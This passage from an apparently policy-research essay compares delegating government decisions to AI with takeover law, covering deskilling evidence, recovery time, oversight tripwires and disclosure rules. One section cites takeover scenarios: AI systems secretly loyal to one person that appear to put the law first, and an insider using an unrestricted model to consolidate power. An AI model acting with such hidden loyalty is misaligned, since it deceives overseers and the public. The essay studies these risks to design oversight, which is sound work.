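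Records change too. A human officer's file contains notes that another officer can follow. Once software handles the files, the agency may store them as scores and codes that only the software can read, and may stop updating the manual for deciding cases by hand. Other offices then adapt. If the system issues rulings within a day, the payments office may set deadlines that depend on that speed.

Supplier contracts can also make control expensive to take back. Suppose an agency would have to spend $3 million to convert its records for a rival's system, and expects to use whichever system it chooses for five years. Its present supplier can charge up to $600,000 a year more than the rival before the agency would save money by switching. The supplier may have chosen its file format for good technical reasons, just as the patent's owner may have had a good reason for its clause. If a law banned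 AI contracts of more than two years, suppliers could offer two-year contracts and rely on the format to keep their customers, much as managers could replace poison pills with embedded defences.

People who gain from delegation to AI can also make it hard to reverse. If an agency cuts 80 posts that cost $80,000 a year each, it saves $6.4 million a year, and the finance ministry soon spends that money on something else. To restore the posts, a minister would have to take the money from whoever now receives it. The managers who ran the project have built their careers on it, and applicants like quick answers. These people may all resist a change in good faith, and some of their objections will be valid.

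One way to soften this resistance, borrowed from golden parachutes, is to pay the people who would lose from a change. A supplier guaranteed a payment for helping the agency move to another system would have less reason to obstruct the move. But the payment has to be modest, because a large one would itself discourage the agency from leaving.

### Whether people lose their skills

An agency might keep its experienced staff but find that they can no longer do the work as well. In a survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) argues that better systems make the problem worse, because reviewers who do less of the work themselves have less first-hand knowledge of it and catch fewer errors.

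The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare the same 19 doctors' performance without it before and after its introduction.

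The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

Patients in the second period were about three years younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The result held after adjustment for both differences. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI over the whole period, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. There was also no sign that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced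 adenomas they found per examination hardly changed, and they found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second, though such small numbers prove little.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

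| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The trial does not refute the Polish study. Its range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall from about 28 to 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI did not help those doctors find more polyps, perhaps because some of them ignored it, and people who ignore a tool are unlikely to lose skills by having it. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they tested doctors after taking the AI away, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so a real loss of skill in Poland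 might fade once the AI is gone.

For three years, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors who used AI for some examinations and not others, and found that the doctors' detection without AI did not decline. But doctors improve with practice over that time, which could hide some loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues write that the studies so far differ too much for definite conclusions.

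Experienced doctors may lose some skill within months, but this is uncertain and any loss could be temporary. It need not harm patients while the AI is working, since in trials AI has typically raised detection by about 8 percentage points, more than the Polish doctors appeared to lose. None of these studies covers people who learned the job with AI from the start. Unlike a doctor with 28 years' experience, they have no habits from working without AI to go back to.

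### Recovery time

An agency's dependence on AI can be measured by its recovery time, which is how long it would need before it could do a task acceptably without its AI system. Suppose an immigration office with 100 case officers bought an AI system and cut the officers to 20. If it can now train 15 a year, it would need about five years and four months to get back to 100.

That assumes nobody leaves. If 10 per cent of the officers leave each year, the office needs about nine years. If 15 per cent leave, it never quite reaches 100 officers, because at that size it would lose 15 a year and train 15. The estimate also assumes that the 20 remaining officers can teach the work, which is doubtful if they have spent years approving drafts.

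Suppose the minister switches the system off anyway, and no officers leave. In the first year, 20 officers decide 2,000 of the 10,000 new cases. If 15 more officers finish training at the end of each year, the office builds up a backlog of 25,500 cases over six years, more than two and a half years' work for the full staff. No minister is likely to accept that, whatever the system has done wrong. The minister has the same formal authority as when the office bought the system, but voters will not forgive the backlog that using it would create. SandRidge's shareholders were in much the same position when their board warned them about the debt.

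The word "acceptably" in the definition leaves room for judgement. If the office could manage with 60 officers by postponing less urgent cases, it would need only 40 more, and its recovery time would be two years and eight months. An agency has to decide in advance what level of service it could accept, because during a crisis it will be tempted to say that only full service is acceptable.

Switching to another supplier's AI system might take only six months. This would free the agency from a bad supplier, but the office would still have 20 officers and would need just as long to recover the ability to do its own work, even if the agency had five suppliers to choose from.

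Recovery time and the unchecked share measure different things. The 20 officers might review the system's drafts well enough to catch 95 per cent of its errors, leaving an unchecked share of only 5 per cent even if AI proposed every decision. They would have effective control of individual cases, but the office would still need more than five years to do without the system. By contrast, an office that kept all 100 officers but let them sign drafts unread would have a very high unchecked share and, if the officers had kept their skills, a short recovery time. A government could correct this in a week by telling the officers to review the drafts before signing them.

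A staggered board can delay a majority of shareholders from taking control of the board by up to two years, and they can read this in the company's charter. The immigration office's delay is more than twice as long, and nobody voted for it or wrote it down.

### Limits on entrenchment

Company law limits entrenchment by restricting what boards may do during a bid, letting courts review defences, and making some defences expire. Each method has a possible counterpart for AI.

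British law relies mostly on board neutrality. Once directors have reason to believe that a bid may be imminent, the City Code forbids them to do anything that could frustrate it unless shareholders approve. The European Union has a similar rule but lets member states opt out, as Germany and the Netherlands did. A government could likewise forbid an agency to become more dependent on an AI system while an outside body reviews its use. Until the review ended, the agency could not extend the supplier's contract, cut trained staff or discard its old procedures. This rule would share a weakness that Arlen and Talley identified in takeover rules that apply only once a bid is under way, because most dependence, like most embedded defences, builds up when no review or bid is under way.

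Delaware lets boards resist, but courts can review their actions. Under the 1985 Unocal ruling, directors must show that they had reasonable grounds to see a threat and that their response was proportionate to it. Judges have given boards a good deal of discretion. *Hedge Fund Activism, Poison Pills, and the Jurisprudence of Threat* examines a case in which the Delaware court upheld a pill that the auctioneer Sotheby's used against an activist fund that was not trying to take over the company. The pill had a low threshold for activists, stopping them at a 10 per cent stake, but let passive investors go to 20 per cent.

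An auditor could similarly ask an agency what problem a contract term or staff cut solved, and whether the agency could have solved it in a way that was easier to undo. The agency will often answer that it saved money, which is true but doesn't help the auditor much. Asking about effects would work better than asking about reasons. If an agency had to estimate its recovery time before and after each large staff cut, nobody would need to work out what its managers intended.

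With an expiry date, control returns without anyone having to win an argument. Canadian regulators long allowed a poison pill to stand for only about 45 to 60 days, enough time to look for a better offer, and a time-based sunset clause ends a founder's extra votes after a set period. Companies rarely remove their own defences, so the default matters a lot. A government could make each delegation to AI lapse after, say, three years unless a minister or legislature renewed it.

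But renewal can become a formality. By the third year, the immigration office may have so few officers that refusing to renew would leave it facing the backlog of 25,500 cases, so the minister will sign. An expiry date on the delegation is a safeguard only if the agency can still manage without the system.

An exit plan is meant to ensure that, and some financial regulators already require one for important services that banks buy from outside. For the immigration office, it would set out who would decide cases, which cases would come first, how the office would get its records back in a form that people can read, and how long recovery would take. An honest estimate of five years and four months is more useful than an assurance that nobody has tested, because the minister can ask what it would cost to shorten the time. Keeping 60 officers instead of 20 would halve it and cost an extra $3.2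 million a year, at $80,000 per officer. Whether the extra officers are worth the money depends on how likely the office is to need them, and for some tasks they will not be.

Staff can test a plan with a manual drill, in which they do a sample of the work with the system switched off. The Decoder reports that experts responding to the Polish study called for regular practice without AI and performance monitoring. The office might give its officers a random 5 per cent of cases to decide unaided and compare their speed and accuracy with earlier years. The drill would reveal fading skills, unreadable records and missing manuals, but not whether the office could find and train another 80 people.

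The Polish study is also a reason not to expect too much from practice alone. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, far more than any agency would schedule as a drill, and their detection rate apparently fell anyway. They had not been told to treat those examinations as practice. A drill with feedback might preserve skills better, but no one has shown this yet. Until someone does, drills are more dependable for measuring skills than for preserving them. A government could refuse to renew a delegation unless the agency had passed a recent drill, so that the minister would learn that recovery time was growing when it was two years rather than five.

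## Where the comparison with takeovers fails

Takeover law deals with identifiable buyers who have a reason to buy, such as Emerson, Schaeffler and Perry. The people who sold to them took the money and left. When an agency delegates to AI, there may be no buyer, no purpose and no way to leave, so some takeover rules would need to be redesigned and others have no counterpart.

### Nobody has to be seeking control

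Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose control without anyone trying to take it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a military example. An army without AI would be outmatched, so governments keep adopting AI until none can remove it without endangering its country.

Takeover rules depend on an identifiable investor to file the report, make the bid and pay the penalty. The Australian research on creeping pointed out that investors don't always have a plan, but there is always an investor to hold to these duties. A drafting tool can't report, bid or pay, and its supplier usually doesn't know how often officials rewrite the drafts. Only the agency using the tool can find out, so the agency must have the duty to report.

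Agencies and investors report inaccurately for different reasons. Investors hide a growing stake because the news would push up the share price. An agency may hide how little its officials check, exaggerate its use of AI to look modern, or not know the truth because it has never planted errors to test whether officials catch them. A takeover regulator can also compare an investor's report with trading records that banks and exchanges already keep. There is no such record of how carefully officials check AI output, so somebody independent would have to run the tests.

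Penalties would have to change too. Some countries take away the voting rights of an investor who hides a stake, which removes the benefit of hiding it. A fine on an agency would come from the taxpayers the rule is meant to protect. A better penalty would be to bar an agency that misreports from extending its tool to new kinds of cases.

When there is no buyer, a regulator also loses an easy way to notice that people have lost control. Votes in a company always add up to 100 per cent, so if some shareholders lose 10 points, others gain 10. Control over results has no fixed total, and Chin and colleagues point out that several parties can lose it at once. They give the example of the payments company Klarna, which reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna shrank its workforce, later admitted that it had gone too far, and began hiring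 again. It had apparently lost some of its ability to deal with customers, but a regulator looking for someone who had gained control would have found nobody. Rules for AI therefore need to measure what an institution can no longer do.

### A majority of decisions is not a majority of votes

A shareholder with 51 per cent of the votes can choose the board and so controls the whole company, but a tool that proposes 51 per cent of an agency's rulings doesn't control the other 49 per cent. The Takeover Panel could defend its 30 per cent threshold because a shareholder with that many votes usually controls the company. No percentage of an agency's decisions gives similar control over the whole agency, so any threshold for AI would be more arbitrary than the Panel's.

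The comparison also fails because votes within a class of shares are equal, while decisions vary in importance. Suppose an office handles 9,000 permit renewals a year, each worth $20 to the applicant, and 1,000 disability awards worth $10,000 each. If AI proposes only the awards, its proposals cover 10 per cent of the decisions but about 98 per cent of the money at stake. Weighting decisions by money would help this office, but it wouldn't help compare a disability award with a decision to take a child into care.

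An agency could also change the count without changing its work. Say software settles whether a visa applicant is eligible, and an officer then makes one decision covering security, criminal record and the final outcome. AI has settled one decision out of two. If the agency starts to record the officer's three judgements separately, AI's share falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the unchecked share falls too.

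Any threshold would need an outside body to define what counts as a decision, and a separate figure for each kind of decision. Some choices shouldn't be counted at all. Setting the income limit for a benefit, for example, affects every later award, so it would be absurd to treat it as one decision in 10,000.

### People who cannot sell

A mandatory bid lets shareholders sell their shares and leave. Citizens have nothing comparable to sell, and no payment would restore their say in how the state treats them. Patients can sometimes change hospitals, but the next hospital may rely on the same AI model. According to figures that Chin and colleagues cite, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through their own software.

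Even a right to have a person decide one's case would be less dependable than a bid, because a bidder must be able to pay every shareholder who accepts. The immigration office that cut its 100 officers to 20 has enough staff to decide at most 2,000 of its 10,000 cases a year. If 5 per cent of applicants ask for a person, the office needs only five officers to decide their cases. If the system makes a notorious mistake and half of applicants ask, the office can't meet at least 3,000 of the 5,000 requests, so the right fails when people most want to use it. An agency that offers this right should have to state how many requests it could meet.

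People who can't leave need ways to object, and public satisfaction is a poor sign that they have kept control. In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), participants in the United Kingdom read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services run by officials or with AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered participants' sense of control. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply when participants read that nobody could assess the AI's decisions, that the government could not easily reverse the change, or that people could not challenge the results.

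The respondents were reacting to short descriptions, and feeling in control is different from being in control. But the experiment suggests that an agency could win people's trust with faster service before they learned about the drawbacks. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", and it is a reason not to treat high approval ratings as consent to further delegation.

### Delegation that is worth having

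Many takeovers improve the company, so the mandatory bid rule allows them but requires the buyer to offer to buy every share. A buyer who expects to run the company much better can often afford that offer, while one who only hopes to exploit the other shareholders gains nothing once they have all sold. The rule also blocks some good takeovers, but no official has to judge which takeovers are good.

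An agency that delegates to AI buys nobody out and so faces no such test, which means somebody has to judge the delegation. Much of it would be judged acceptable. Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and that AI can make better diagnoses than many doctors. Software can also be easier to correct, since one update can remove an error that an agency would otherwise have to train forty referees to avoid.

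Delay also does harm. If officials decide 10,000 cases a year and get 5 per cent wrong, but would get 2 per cent wrong with a new tool, holding the tool back for a year means 300 extra wrong decisions. Crossing a threshold should therefore normally lead to a review, and to a halt only where the agency could not correct a serious failure in time.

### When control passes to other people

Sometimes there is an acquirer after all, possibly the supplier or the few officials who configure the system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive at an AI company, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to its next system and uses it to consolidate power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar about AI systems secretly loyal to one person. Such systems might appear to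 put the law first while advancing that person's interests, and a few compromised ones could be copied into an entire workforce. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI projects.

The share of decisions that go unchecked can't show who has control. It could be 60 per cent whether the supplier, two technicians or nobody determined the results. An inspector could find out by picking a change in the results and looking for whoever could bring it about. The change might be one that a minister wants, such as fewer refusals of visa applicants who have only minor convictions.

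| Who could bring the change about | What an inspector would find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The minister, through the officials | Officials rewrite the drafts and refusals fall | None needed |
| The supplier | Only the supplier can change the system, and it can do so without the agency's consent | A veto over updates, and a second supplier |
| A few technical staff | They can change a setting without anyone else noticing | Two people to approve each change, and a log that outsiders read |
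| Nobody | Officials sign whatever they get, and new settings have unpredictable effects | More trained officials, and fewer uses of the system |

The inspector could test new settings on copies of last year's files, so no applicant would be affected. More than one row may apply, for example if the supplier and the technicians can each change the results.

Choosing the wrong remedy could waste years. A second supplier would not help an office whose officials sign every draft, because they would sign the new supplier's drafts too. Hiring more officials would not stop a technician from changing a setting, though they could help by noticing the change in the drafts and objecting. Takeover law is most useful where the supplier or an insider has control, because the controller can be identified. The law could require a supplier to declare who can alter its model and what other interests they have,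 much as an American investor with more than 5 per cent of a company's shares must declare its plans.

A supplier isn't dangerous merely because it is large. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. One would also have to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Spreading powerful AI among many organisations isn't automatically safe either, because the AI may then be harder to monitor.

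### What agency law does better

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as lawyers and brokers. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses ideas from agency law and the economics of delegation to examine AI agents, which can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Kolt does not claim that agency law applies to them directly, since the usual view in American law is that a program is an instrument of whoever uses it.

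A human agent must tell the principal any facts the principal would want to know. The agent must also stay within the authority granted, interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask what they mean. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying what it may sell or how it may advertise. Human agents also owe loyalty, so they can't profit from the principal's secrets. They normally need the principal's consent to delegate the work, except in an emergency.

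These duties apply from the first task, while takeover rules mostly apply only once a threshold is crossed. Agency law is therefore a better guide to how a drafting tool should behave day to day, such as when it should flag a doubt or refer a question to the referee. It also deals better with suppliers that want profit rather than control. No takeover rule would apply if a supplier used a customer's confidential information to train new models, which Kolt notes is a risk because for-profit companies build the most advanced AI agents.

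Enforcement is harder with AI than in takeovers because fines and bonuses don't motivate software, and its failures often come from incompetence rather than disloyalty. People also struggle to monitor systems that work much faster than they do. Kolt therefore proposes making the people and companies behind AI agents liable for harm, and keeping records of what the agents do.

More fundamentally, agency law presupposes a principal who is in charge. A visa office could lose control even to an honest, loyal and obedient tool if its officials forgot how to decide cases themselves. Wuttke and colleagues, who use the same economics, point out that the principal can dictate terms in the standard model, which a government may be unable to do once it depends on outside suppliers and has lost its own experts. The tool's loyalty to the office would not protect visa applicants either, because they are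 not its principals. Kolt considers it an open question whose interests AI agents should serve.

### What administrative law does better

Administrative law governs how legislatures give power to agencies and how agencies use it. Caputo sees a parallel with AI because agencies often know more than the legislators and judges who supervise them, and may pursue different goals. Caputo writes about governing AI, a narrower subject than delegation in general, and calls the analysis preliminary, but several of its lessons would also apply to a benefits office.

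The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that some choices about AI, such as the thresholds for critical risks, might likewise need to stay with people or under their close direction. Reserving such choices avoids much of the counting problem, because a legislature can keep the power to set a benefit's income limit without working out what percentage of decisions that represents.

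American agencies must also give their true reasons and usually consult the public before making rules, duties that suit people who cannot leave. Caputo hopes that tools for examining how AI systems reason could make those systems easier to hold to account than human agencies. Kolt is more cautious, noting that the reasoning an AI agent writes down may not reflect how it works.

Administrative law is much worse than takeover law at detecting a gradual shift in who really decides. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the US Supreme Court considered a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Telecoms companies must pay a share of their revenue into the fund; in early 2022 the rate was 25.2 per cent. A private non-profit company projects the fund's costs, adds up the companies' revenue estimates and sends the figures to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for approval.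 The challengers argued that Congress had given away too much power to the FCC, and the FCC too much to the private company.

The Court rejected both arguments, six to three. It held that the FCC "is in control", according to Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers’ Research Means*, which adds that the Court has not struck down a delegation by Congress under the "intelligible principle" test in about 90 years. It mattered to the Court that the FCC could "review and revise" anything the company proposed, according to Inside Global Tech's *Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of the Universal Service Fund* (2025). But the justices would not examine whether the FCC was a rubber stamp in practice, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* (2025).

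That may be a sensible way to decide whether an arrangement is constitutional, since judges would otherwise have to investigate how carefully officials read their papers. But it settles only who has formal authority. A takeover regulator applying a factual test, or a British court looking for a shadow director, would ask how often the FCC had changed the company's figures.

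## Tripwires and disclosure rules for delegation to AI

A tripwire is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that forces a report, a review or a halt. A legislature can require an agency to report how well its officials check a computer's proposals, rather than wait for a court to ask whether they merely sign them. It can also decide beforehand what happens if the checking is poor. Governments already have several tripwires for AI, but most are triggered by a product, an accident or a powerful new model.

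### Existing rules

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | A high-risk use of AI | Nobody, but makers and users must provide for oversight | – | Starts December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| EU AI Act, registration | A high-risk system goes on sale, or a public body starts using one | The maker or the public body | An EU database | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
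| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights | The maker | A national authority | Formally applies since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A very large model, or a safety incident | The developer | The public and a state office | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A very large model, or a safety incident | The developer | The public and a state office | Due in January 2027 |
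| EU financial rules (DORA) | A technology contract, or a function that becomes important | Banks, insurers and similar firms | Their supervisor | In force |
| US federal inventories | Each use of AI | The agency | The public | Yearly |

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when people use it for purposes such as hiring, policing, migration or access to public services. The high-risk rules would probably cover tools like Canada's visa sorting and Nevada's drafting tool if they were used in Europe. Makers must design such systems so that people can override or stop them, and organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's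 *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gave Brussels more time, and that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding.

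The late standards matter because the Act does not say clearly what counts as human oversight. Manheim and Homewood note that a code of practice was supposed to supply the details but did not, which leaves the job to the bodies that write technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it keeps updated, reports that those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Until they define oversight, an agency whose officials sign every draft without reading it may be able to argue that it complies.

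Because *Article 113* now postpones the Act's rules on which systems are high-risk, there is probably nothing to register before December 2027, even though the registration requirement itself is not postponed. Even then, a public body's entry need not show how many decisions the system handles or how often officials depart from its proposals.

Under *Article 73*, the maker of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died and 2 days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. An organisation that uses the system must tell the maker immediately, which means within 24 hours under EU guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). These duties also depend on the postponed definition of high-risk, so it is doubtful whether they bind anyone yet.

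The European Commission wants incident reports to reveal risks early. They may do so when a product is faulty, but an agency can lose control without an incident, as the benefits office could have if its tool had been more accurate.

The two American state laws apply to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and must report safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California also requires regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from a company's use of its own models. This requirement comes closer to covering delegation inside AI companies, but the summaries can omit how much of the research the models now direct. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports such laws and argues that AI is advancing too fast for transparency alone to be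 enough.

Europe's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, has something closer to a cumulative trigger. A bank must tell its supervisor when it plans to buy technology for an important function, and also when a function that already relies on bought-in technology *becomes* important, which can happen without a new contract. DORA might well require a bank to report a lending tool that starts with small overdrafts and, over five years, comes to handle every mortgage.

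The bank must also have a tested plan for leaving the supplier, and supervisors count how many firms depend on each supplier. But the rules mainly address a supplier's failure. A bank could have an excellent plan for switching to another supplier's AI even if none of its loan officers could still assess a loan.

American federal agencies list their uses of AI every year. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires extra safeguards if AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people. This is a sensible test of who really decides, but agencies apply it to each use separately, and they take on no new duties when their total use of AI grows.

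Proposed reports on job losses would measure a cumulative change, though not control itself. A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off and how many posts they had left empty because of AI. Counting the empty posts would catch agencies that shrink by not replacing people who retire. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called in June 2026 for better tracking of AI's effects on jobs, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). The bill would rely on employers to say why they cut posts, so a manager who cut 30 posts after buying an AI tool could truthfully attribute the cuts to a smaller budget and leave them out of the report.

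If the benefits office were in Europe and also had to report job losses, buying the drafting tool would require an entry in the database, and cutting a third of the posts might appear in a job-loss report. The office would not have to disclose that appeals had doubled a second time or that it had decided to stop reviewing half of the rulings.

### Proposed measures and limits

Kulveit and colleagues want to measure human influence over whole societies. For the economy, they suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, AI's share of national output, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Their political measures include AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security services. They also include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed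 content people still create.

Unsupervised spending is probably the most practical of these. Suppose a company lets an AI purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 at a time without approval, and the agent makes 10,000 purchases a year averaging $3,000. Its unsupervised spending is $30 million a year, which an auditor can check against bank statements. If the agent needs $20,000 of parts, it can avoid the limit by placing four orders, but the annual total still includes them. The total would not include orders that a manager approved without reading.

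The fraction of major decisions that AI mainly makes is much harder to measure, because somebody has to define "major" and "mainly". A company could list the types of major decision in advance, such as budgets, acquisitions and site closures. But it may make only 40 such decisions a year, too few to plant errors in. Instead, the directors could write down their own choice before they see the system's recommendation. If the two differ in 25 cases and the directors switch to the system's choice in 20 of them, the system has a lot of real authority. They may have switched because its advice was good, so the figure doesn't show that anything is wrong, but it is a reason to look at the 20 cases.

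Kulveit and colleagues also consider limits on what AI may decide or own, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Such limits sacrifice some of the value AI could provide, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a more detailed plan for AI companies, with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced development. Amodei opposes a general pause. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models as an experiment.

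The wait would probably gain less time than it seems to. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the group's forecasting model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In an earlier essay, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. These estimates all come from one model of how AI progress speeds up, so their agreement adds little confidence.

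Lifland calls the idea promising but wants a longer wait and caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop.

Companies could also avoid a waiting period by creeping. Suppose the law required a wait only when a model scored at least five points higher than the previous one on some capability scale. A company that introduced a model four points better every quarter would never have to wait. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous.

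The wait also doesn't depend on how much research people still direct. When it ends, the company may give the new model any share of the work, from one per cent to all of it. The wait would be more useful if the company's internal evaluators used it to plant errors in the model's work, and the company had to publish how many its staff caught.

Many of the methods and institutions that such plans need don't exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework specified its override of state laws in far more detail than its measurement methods, its thresholds or the institutions that would carry out the assessments.

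### A rule with three levels

A rule aimed at the gradual transfer of decisions could use the unchecked share to detect weak review, and recovery time to detect dependence. No government has adopted the rule below, and its levels are illustrative.

| Level | Unchecked share | Recovery time | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10% | 6 months | The agency publishes both figures within 30 days and says where it plans to use the system next |
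| Independent review | 25% | 1 year | An outside auditor tests the reviewers and runs a manual drill, and the agency may not extend the system or cut trained staff until the auditor reports |
| Renewed decision | 50% | 2 years | The minister or legislature decides in public whether to continue, and on what terms |

An agency calculates both measures separately for each kind of decision, and it reaches a level as soon as either measure does. If it has not tested its reviewers in the past year, it must assume that they catch nothing. This gives an agency that thinks its reviewers are careful a reason to test them.

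The benefits office would have reached the second level when its tool began drafting every ruling, with its unchecked share at 30 per cent. It could not have cut a third of its posts until the auditor had reported. If it had then made the cuts, the share would have reached 50 per cent, and the minister would have had to decide, before appeals doubled again, whether to continue.

The immigration office shows why the rule also needs to include recovery time. Its unchecked share never passed 5 per cent, even as the number of officers fell from 100 to 20. If the office can train 15 officers a year and nobody leaves, it would have had to publish a notice at 92 officers and undergo a review at 85. The minister would have had to decide at 70, when rehiring was still realistic.

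The software company that doubled its output is a harder case. Even on the most favourable estimate, its unchecked share was 29 per cent, which reached the second level. But the company had found no rise in faulty changes, so an auditor might have concluded that it should carry on as before and test its reviewers once a year.

Different decisions will need different levels. A government might halve the levels for decisions that nobody can undo, such as deporting someone, and exempt others, such as renewing fishing permits.

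The top level also needs a fallback in case the minister does nothing. It could freeze the system at its present size and require the agency to hire and train people until its recovery time fell below a year. An automatic shutdown would be less credible, because everyone would know it was too reckless to carry out in an office that can't cope without the system.

### The creep case

Suppose AI's share of an agency's decisions starts at zero and rises by 4 percentage points every quarter. If the agency must report only quarterly rises of 5 points or more, it never has to report, even though the share reaches 48 per cent in three years. If it must report when the share reaches 20 per cent, it has to do so in the fifth quarter.

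Legislators could fix the first rule by measuring the change since the last report instead of since the last quarter. The agency would then report an 8-point rise in the second quarter, another in the fourth, and so on, for six reports in three years. That would be much better than no reports, but each one would look like the one before it, and a reader would have to add them up to see that AI now proposed nearly half of the agency's decisions.

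The 20 per cent level is simple and takes little work to check, but it does not distinguish an agency whose officials read every draft from one whose officials read none. The next table shows when the unchecked share would trigger the three-level rule if AI's share kept rising at the same rate.

| Reviewers | Notice | Independent review | Renewed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 70% of planted errors throughout | 9th quarter | 21st quarter | Never |
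| Catch 70% at first, then 3 points less each quarter | 6th quarter | 11th quarter | 17th quarter |
| Untested, so the rule assumes they catch nothing | 3rd quarter | 7th quarter | 13th quarter |

After three years, AI proposes 48 per cent of decisions in each of the three cases. The unchecked share is about 14 per cent in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. In the third, it counts as 48 per cent because the agency has not tested its reviewers. Unless it does, the minister will have to decide within months. If the reviewers are tested and catch 70 per cent, the unchecked share falls to 14 per cent and the agency is no longer at the review level.

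In the first case the minister never has to decide, even if AI ends up proposing everything, because the unchecked share cannot pass 30 per cent. That is reasonable if the officials keep their skills. If the agency also lets its trained staff go, the tripwire should be based on recovery time instead.

### How the rule could fail

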